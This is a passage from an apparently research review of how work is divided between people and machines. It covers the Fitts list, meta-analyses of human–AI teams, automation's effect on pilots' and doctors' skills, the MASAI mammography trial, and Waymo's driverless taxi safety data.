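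The usefulness ratings are averages and the other figures are medians. Each pixel of damage counted for 100 points, so the median participant did damage equivalent to about 124 pixels when the robot steered and the person pressed, and a fifth of a pixel when the person steered and the robot pressed. The two shared arrangements took about the same time. Participants found the arrangement that follows the Fitts list less tiring and less frustrating.

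Giving up the steering also cut their sense of autonomy by about two-thirds, while giving up the pressing barely reduced it. Mol and colleagues suggest that whoever steers decides where the work happens and moves it toward the goal, while whoever presses only adjusts how strongly the tool acts at that spot.

These results support the list as a guide to sharing the work, but neither shared arrangement was faster or more accurate than a person working alone. Letting the robot press did spare people physical effort, which matters in a job that can injure joints and muscles. On speed alone, the best choice would have been to give the robot both functions. But Mol and colleagues had set the robot's speed close to the limit of what a person could physically achieve, and had programmed its path over the damage. On a real blade somebody has to find the damage first, which takes the kind of perception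 listed as a human strength.

Participants rated supervising the robot second, ahead of doing the whole job by hand. This is surprising, because they reported little autonomy and Fitts and his colleagues thought monitoring was a poor job. Mol and colleagues think participants valued the relief from physical effort and time pressure. Supervising also gave them something to do, because the robot was made to stray off the damage at fixed points to keep them engaged.

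This ranking is uncertain, because only the arrangement in which the robot steered and the person pressed scored reliably worse than supervising. The differences between supervising and the other two arrangements could be due to chance. The supervised trials lasted less than eight minutes in total, well short of the twenty minutes that von Tiesenhausen gave as the limit for sustained attention. Mol and colleagues acknowledge that people might like supervising less over a long period.

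Even in a short session, supervisors usually let some of the robot's mistakes through. Mol and colleagues write that this arrangement produced the least overblending, but the medians in their table are lower for both arrangements in which the person steered, though those differences were not statistically significant either. All the participants were physically healthy and aged 22 to 42, and 22 of them were men, so an older workforce might value the physical relief more.

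### Whether a pair beats the better partner

A machine can improve a person's performance even if the pair does no better than the machine would alone. Complementarity is a stronger result, in which the pair does better than either would alone. To measure it, researchers need to score the person alone, the machine alone and the pair on the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected the experiments that reported all three. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which supplied 370 comparisons. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

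g = (pair's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

They also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, the human–machine pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever side was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Judged only by the performance the researchers measured, using the stronger side by itself would have been better on average.

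Comparing a human-machine team with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard. A manager could match it only by already knowing which side was better at the task, and the higher of two measured scores is slightly more likely to have benefited from luck. A hospital might also keep a person in the process to catch rare but very harmful mistakes, which barely affect an average accuracy score.

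The averages differed greatly between kinds of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better side by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that both sides can contribute to creative work because some parts need insight and others are routine filling-in that a machine can do.

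Which side was stronger mattered more. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared with the same kind of AI advice in an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice | Best possible if errors were unrelated |
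|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is this report's own calculation, which multiplies the two error rates as in the earlier example of the robot and its operator. It assumes that someone always picks the right answer when either the person or the AI has it. By this measure, participants chose well between their own answers and the AI's on birds but badly on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task also tend to be good at telling when to trust the AI. Participants judged reviews only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling an AI that was right almost three-quarters of the time.

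The explanation is plausible, but the 2024 analysis did not test it. If the explanation is correct, people are least able to supervise a machine at the tasks where it now outperforms them.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that having an AI state its confidence or explain its reasoning made no reliable difference to how well a person and the AI performed together. Researchers had hoped that either would help people judge the AI's advice.

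Very few of these experiments tested a division of work. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision, so both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance, as a designer using a Fitts list would. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work helps.

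### The same question for generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with results up to 26 October 2026. The new analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and shares almost no studies with the old one.

Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). When Vaccaro and colleagues removed unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that pairs have become worse, because the margins of error overlap.

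Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The other 91 per cent can show whether staff do better with the AI than without it, but not whether staff and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

In the new analysis, pairs came closer to complementarity in experiments where each side did a different part of the job. This result is encouraging for function allocation, but the evidence is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would look significant by chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

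Another reason for caution is that AI agents did nearly all the analysis. They searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent running on another company's models check 30 more. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and the checking agent could have made the same mistakes as the others.

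Every list of human and machine strengths goes out of date, and the automation addresses this problem. Most reviews become outdated because repeating them takes so much work, but this one reruns on a schedule. It still cannot be fully current because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and a model may have several successors by the time an experiment with it passes review.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

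The best-known experiment on professional work with generative AI shows how hard it can be for people to know when to use it. In 2023 Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They published the results as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that year and a journal article in March 2026. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Harvard Business School, 2026) reports the figures from the journal version.

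One assignment was to develop and market a new product, which involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of its parts, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

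| Group | Correct on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 60% |

Many consultants followed the AI to the wrong answer. The group that received the introduction, which was meant to help them use GPT-4 well, did worst, possibly because it made them rely on the AI more.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, and the AI's answers may look equally convincing on both. A list entry such as "machines are better at business analysis" would have been right about some of a consultant's tasks but not others.

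Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test gained more from AI than those in the upper half, improving by 31 per cent compared with 11 per cent. A comparison between the AI and an average consultant would hide this difference.

*Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026) quotes the larger gains from the 2023 working paper, which put the improvement in quality at over 40 per cent. Kalman and Wan also describe two ways successful users worked. Centaurs, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues called them, gave some parts of the task to the AI and kept others, while Cyborgs went back and forth with it throughout. The consultants chose these styles themselves, so the experiment does not show which works better. Consultants who used the AI also had ideas that were better individually but more alike as a group, which matters to a firm that wants a wide choice of ideas.

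The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it shows how much GPT-4 helped the consultants but not whether the two together did better than the model would have by itself. It also tested the frontier of only one model, in 2023. The brand case shows that such traps exist, but current models may not miss the same clue.

### Stronger models, the same grade

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied what happens to shared work as language models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they also graded what the models produced by themselves.

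People working without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks. The weaker models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and people who used them raised the result to about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 or slightly higher alone, but people who used them also scored about 4.3, so they made those models' work worse.

This single experiment shows the same pattern as the 2024 meta-analysis, and it shows how an arrangement can go out of date without anyone noticing. A manager who checked only that staff did better with AI than without it would have been satisfied with every model. Yet the staff went from improving the AI's work to making it worse, while the grade of the finished work stayed the same.

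Merali suggests that people work to a fixed standard and stop once the result seems good enough. The pay makes this less convincing, because a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's earnings, and anyone with one of the strongest models could often have earned that bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Participants may have been unable to recognise an answer better than their own, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspected of the people judging hotel reviews.

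Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 per cent, although the quality of assisted work did not rise. The gains from AI were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software. Merali thinks this result may understate what the models could do, because participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools.

The study is a preprint by one researcher. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and reported their own professional experience. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, so the results may not apply to a long project in which a person knows things about the client that the model does not.

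### When the automation fails

These experiments mostly measure how people perform while the machine works normally, but many organisations keep a person in the system for the times when it does not. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects people's performance in both situations. They counted automation as greater when its level rose at any stage of the work or when it extended to a later stage.

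More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine chose an action instead of only analysing information, as a collision warning does when it tells pilots to climb. A likely reason is that pilots who don't have to choose the manoeuvre can stop thinking about the traffic.

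A designer therefore has to weigh ordinary days against bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators handle 90 per cent of situations well with partial automation and 95 per cent with fuller automation. When the automation fails, they handle 70 per cent well if it was partial and 40 per cent if it was fuller. If f is the share of situations in which the automation fails, the two designs perform equally well when:

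90 − 20f = 95 − 55f

This gives f = 1/7, so fuller automation is better on average if the system fails in fewer than one situation in seven. Nearly all working systems are more reliable than that. But fuller automation can be better on average and still lead to a rare disaster. Making the machine more reliable increases the average benefit of fuller automation, but it also gives operators fewer failures to practise on.

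Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, and the pattern may not apply everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Trained operators with procedures and colleagues may cope with failures in ways that a student in a laboratory cannot. A plant designer would need to test the crews who will run the plant.

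### Accuracy against enjoyment

All of these comparisons rank results by performance. Mol and colleagues' participants, however, had the least autonomy in the fastest arrangement. Fitts and his colleagues wanted human tasks to be interesting in themselves, but they did not say how much performance a manager should give up for that.

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how much accuracy people would give up for a worker's enjoyment. Two hundred Americans recruited online played a manager assigning projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project they saw how much more or less accurate the worker would be than the AI, by up to 35 points either way, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). Together, the participants saw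 all 315 combinations of 15 accuracy gaps and 21 levels of enjoyment.

Collins and colleagues then fitted a formula to the choices:

chance of choosing the person = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = constant + 0.09 × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + 0.03 × enjoyment

They call the ratio of the two weights the exchange rate, which is the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. The rounded weights above give 3, and the exact ones give 3.46. If the AI is 10 points more accurate, the person has to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work to cancel out the AI's lead. A lower rate means the manager gives enjoyment more weight.

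Participants cared more about sparing workers an unpleasant project than about giving them a pleasant one. The rate was 3.01 when the project was less enjoyable than the worker's usual task and 4.05 when it was more enjoyable.

In a second experiment with 600 other participants, the researchers labelled each project as having low, medium or high stakes.

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per accuracy point | Enjoyment needed to offset a 10-point AI lead |
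|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | about 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | about 40 |
| High | 6.11 | about 61 |

Enjoyment still affected the choices when the stakes were high, but a worker had to enjoy the project about twice as much as in the low-stakes case to keep it.

How the rate changed with the stakes is more informative than the figure of 3.46, because the size of an enjoyment point is arbitrary. If the scale had run from −10 to 10, the same preferences would have given a rate of about 0.35. The participants were not managing real workers, and the researchers told them exactly how much accuracy and enjoyment to expect, which real managers seldom know. Real managers would also have to consider whether an unhappy employee might leave. People from other countries may make different choices.

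Companies may also ask a language model to assign the work. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 models, and most also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment. But the models responded to the stakes much more strongly than people did. Seventeen gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and nineteen gave it less at high stakes. Five never chose a less accurate worker for enjoyment when the stakes were high. An employee might therefore keep or lose a favourite task depending on whether a person or a model decides.

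The exchange rate also gives a rough idea of how far AI can pull ahead before people hand over a task they enjoy. Since the enjoyment scale stops at 100, even the most enjoyable project can make up for an AI lead of only about 29 points at the average rate (100 / 3.46), or about 16 points at high stakes. A designer who followed a Fitts list literally would hand the project over as soon as the AI was ahead.

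## Deployed systems: what happened after machines took over functions

An experiment can show that a machine outperforms people at a task, but employers, regulators and customers decide whether it takes over. The record of their decisions is harder to interpret than an experiment, because there is seldom a similar workplace that kept the old arrangement for comparison. The longest record comes from air traffic control, the system for which Fitts and his colleagues wrote their list.

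### Air traffic control

Computers in busy control centres now do nearly all the posting and calculating that controllers told Hartman a machine could do. They match each radar echo to its flight plan, show the aircraft's call sign, altitude and speed on the screen, and pass the details to the next sector, where a controller accepts the flight with a keystroke instead of a telephone call. They also project each aircraft's path and warn the controller if two will come too close. As a last resort, a collision-avoidance system on board tells pilots to climb or descend.

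Controllers still decide which aircraft goes first and what altitude and heading each one gets. They give most instructions by voice, although text messages now carry some routine clearances. Sheridan wrote in *Automation as alien* (2014) that controllers' workstations did not yet have the kind of automation found in autopilots. Tools at levels 2 to 5 of his scale, which offer options or act only with approval, were appearing there. That is still broadly true of American and European centres. Today's arrangement is closest to the last of the four operator roles in the 1951 report, in which people keep primary control with much better equipment.

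The report's prediction that people would have intensive duties has therefore held for three-quarters of a century, but not necessarily because controllers are better at the work. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned a system called AERA, in which a computer would eventually have found conflict-free routes and issued the clearances itself. The wider modernisation programme ran far over budget, and the agency cut it back in 1994, although nobody had shown that people separate aircraft better than a finished AERA would have.

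Another problem, which had worried Fitts's group, was how people would take over from machines. Sheridan asked whether a controller would have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft if software watched the traffic and called the controller only when a collision threatened.

Handing over even a small function can create new work for people. In July 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. The controller told one crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. They followed the controller. The other aircraft also descended, following its own system's instruction, and the two collided, killing 71 people. The controller could not see the systems' instructions, and the rules on which instruction to follow were unclear. International rules now require pilots to follow the system. A Fitts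 list would correctly assign last-second avoidance to a machine, but it doesn't cover choosing between two conflicting instructions.

Staffing figures do not measure how much work the computers have saved. The US Government Accountability Office counted about 13,200 FAA controllers in late 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than ten years earlier, while flights had increased by about a tenth. Automation may explain part of the difference. But government shutdowns and the pandemic had interrupted hiring and training, and many controllers were working overtime to cover the gaps. No country handles the same traffic without the computers, so there is nothing to compare the figures with.

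### Bainbridge's ironies

Pilots have handed over much more of their work than controllers have, so they are a better test of what happens to the people who remain. Lisanne Bainbridge set out the best-known argument about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her main subject was industrial plants that run continuous processes, but she also drew on flight decks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

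1. Designers think operators are unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. He also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner.
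3. It also requires knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. They need an up-to-date picture of the process too. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one, but someone who has to act at once cannot.
4. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over. He therefore needs more skill than normal and a lighter workload, just when he has less skill and more to do.
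5. Nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do the watching. Then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
6. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, who therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

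Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that idea seemed laughable. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

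She also objected to some later Fitts lists counting "graceful degradation", or getting worse gradually, as a human advantage. She thought engineers should not copy it in machines, because a machine that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. The automatic device in Pulliam and colleagues' coolant leak example did this.

Bainbridge reasoned largely from what psychologists knew about memory and attention, supported by a few studies and anecdotes. In one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also suspected that the automated systems of 1983 relied on skills their operators had learned in manual plants, and that later generations of operators would not have them.

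### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the claims about skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed parts of the automation in turn. Sometimes the pilots had to steer without the autopilot, or without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Sometimes they navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments or groups of instruments fail.

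The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When they flew the arrival with neither autopilot nor flight director, they missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments, compared with 4 and 1 on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
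|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot flew the whole route by radio beacon without an error, so Bainbridge's third step fits these pilots better than her second. Casner and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment from 1971, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their control skills but lost many of their mental skills.

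Dividing a task between a person and a machine can make performance worse. When the pilots had to abandon an approach and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases if they steered while the automation controlled the engines, but in only 2 of 32 if they did everything by hand. The automation may hold speed well by itself but not when someone else is steering, or the pilots may not have understood how it behaved in that arrangement. Sheridan describes a real accident of this kind, in which the crew of Asiana Flight 214 approached San Francisco in 2013 with the engine control in a mode that did not maintain airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed, and the aircraft hit a sea wall.

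Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. When the flight computer was navigating, about 20 per cent of their thoughts were on something else, against 5 per cent when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation among 16 pilots, and pilots who find navigation hard might also be less interested in following it.

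The study cannot prove that automation caused the errors. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had flown without automation. The test was also harsher than normal flying because the copilot, who was working for the researchers, had been told not to point out mistakes.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Automation, the cause given in the subtitle, is not the only possible explanation. Long-haul pilots also fly only a few flights a month, so they would get little landing practice even in an old aircraft. The pilots had also not been assigned to their fleets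 at random.

Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on all five. Surveys of pilots' confidence are therefore a poor way to find out whether they have lost a skill.

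Airlines may still have been right to automate. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since 1983, while cockpits have become more automated. Engines, weather forecasts and training also improved over that period, and every major airline automated at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the accident record how much of the improvement came from automation. But the fall in accidents makes it unlikely that the loss of skill outweighed everything else.

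### Radiologists after 2016

Radiology became a test case because Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The first evidence seemed to support him. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The test covered only one disease in 420 images, and the radiologists did not have the patients' histories.

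Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income had risen to about 520,000 dollars, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

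The distinction between a function and a job explains much of his mistake. Researchers who observed radiologists in three Vancouver hospitals found in 2013 that the radiologists spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest talking to other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. Even if a program had taken over all the interpretation, someone would still have had to do the other work. Doctors were also ordering more scans, so greater demand could absorb the time saved by faster reading. Liability and regulation favoured keeping a doctor's name on the report.

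AI may have saved work even though the number of radiologists rose, since hospitals might have needed still more of them without it. The prediction may also have discouraged recruits and so helped to cause a shortage that then looked like evidence against it. In a 2020 survey, about half of British medical students said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

### A trial with a control group

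The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, avoided these problems for one function, reading mammograms. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022 the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which a program first rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

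| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have done harm, and if the extra cancers were all of that kind, the number appearing between screenings would not be expected to fall. That number was 12 per cent lower, but the difference could be due to chance, so the researchers could claim only that the new arrangement was no worse on this measure.

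The program mainly decided how much human attention each image received. This resembles learning to defer, except that a person looked at every image. The result fits poorly with the discouraging average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, perhaps because MASAI had no group in which the program read the mammograms alone. The trial therefore cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the program. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of marking them.

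A German study of about 463,000 women, over four times as many as MASAI, also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7. But unlike MASAI, it was not randomised. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so the researchers had to correct statistically for differences between the two groups of images, and they could correct only for differences they had recorded.

### Colonoscopists who went back to working alone

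A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) examined how AI affected doctors, whereas MASAI had followed the women being screened. Four centres had started to use AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI after its introduction with examinations from the three months before.

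The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in examinations done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

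Many people took this as proof that AI had made the doctors worse, as Bainbridge would have expected. The speed might have surprised her, though, since the doctors still worked without AI on a large share of their patients.

The study had no group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate. The workload clearly rose, from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors find less. The patients may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors.

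The detection rate in the examinations with AI is a further reason for doubt. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the same doctors had achieved without help a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises the rate. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer growths to find. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

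A better test would randomly assign doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it. Until somebody runs that test, the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

### Driverless taxis

In 2004, Levy and Murnane's left turn across traffic was a standard example of human work. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By September 2026 it operated in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Regulators' data discussed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show about 357,000 rides a week in California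 that month, about 50% more than a year earlier. But General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

People still do almost all the driving. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's total in about 45 minutes.

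Driverless cars also create the kinds of new task for people that critics of the substitution myth had in mind. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so this work grows with the fleet. Other staff have to fetch cars that cannot go on. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated cars were usually standing still when hit, so damage does not explain the difference. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home.

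The safety comparisons strongly favour the machine. Waymo publishes the largest one, which compares the crash reports it must file under federal rules with police records of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

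At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have been expected to have 404. The advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang analysed, the automated car was far more often the one hit, so the remaining crashes are largely due to other people's driving.

Waymo has a stake in these results, so it matters who else has checked them. Its researchers published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal, and the company releases the underlying data. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results as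 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. The advantage was nearly as large against new cars with modern driver assistance. The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Jang reports that the institute found 68 per cent fewer police-reported crashes, a smaller reduction but for a broader class of crash.

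These comparisons are all observational, because nobody assigns trips at random to a driverless car or a person. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Its human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is right for judging the effect on a city's roads but cannot show that the system is safer than a sober professional taxi driver. Deaths are too rare to compare with any confidence, since at the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over Waymo's whole distance.

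Empty cars complicate the injury figures further, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Jang found that about half of the cars in driverless crashes had no passenger, and that this accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash caused an injury. Airbag deployment is a better measure because it depends mainly on the force of the impact, and Waymo's advantage on it is just as large.

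Counting miles driven without a rider also makes Waymo's crash rate per mile look lower. In California, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles between July and September 2026 had no rider. If that share applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, compared with 0.67 per million total miles. The higher rate is still about a third of the human figure.

Jang took another approach to the left turn, asking what kinds of crashes automated cars have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for automated cars as for human drivers. A language model had sorted the crashes using descriptions written by the operators, and its classifications tended to reflect their point of view. Of 26 crashes in which the official data showed the automated car hitting another vehicle, the model identified only 7. Its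 sorting of turning crashes could not be checked in the same way. Route planners may also avoid difficult left turns, which would reduce the number of crashes without better driving.

Waymo's record covers five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow, and its benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways. The company paused its freeway service for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it at the end of July. Someone deciding whether driverless taxis are ready for a snowy city or a long freeway journey would need new measurements in those conditions, however many miles the cars have driven in Phoenix.

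## Surveys and forecasts: what people believe machines can do

Waymo's crash figures took years of driving to collect, while a survey asking people what machines do better takes a few weeks and can cover a whole Fitts list. But the answers show what respondents believe, so their value depends on what respondents know and how soon they notice that machines have improved.

### A vote on the 1951 statements

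Critics often call the 1951 list outdated. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) tested whether people still agreed with it by surveying 249 engineering master's students through an electronic voting system and 2,948 people from 103 countries through a crowdsourcing website. For each of the list's eleven statements, respondents chose whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people.

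Respondents thought that machines were now better than people at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the 1951 list had credited to people. De Winter and Hancock point out that the 1951 report had anticipated some of these disagreements, for example by acknowledging that instruments could detect some things that eyes and ears cannot.

With 2,948 respondents, the survey measures opinion precisely, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points on a two-way choice, but asking more people does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Respondents also had to interpret very short statements. Someone who thinks of a thermal camera when asked about detection is not answering the question Fitts's group had in mind, which was about the faintest light an eye can register.

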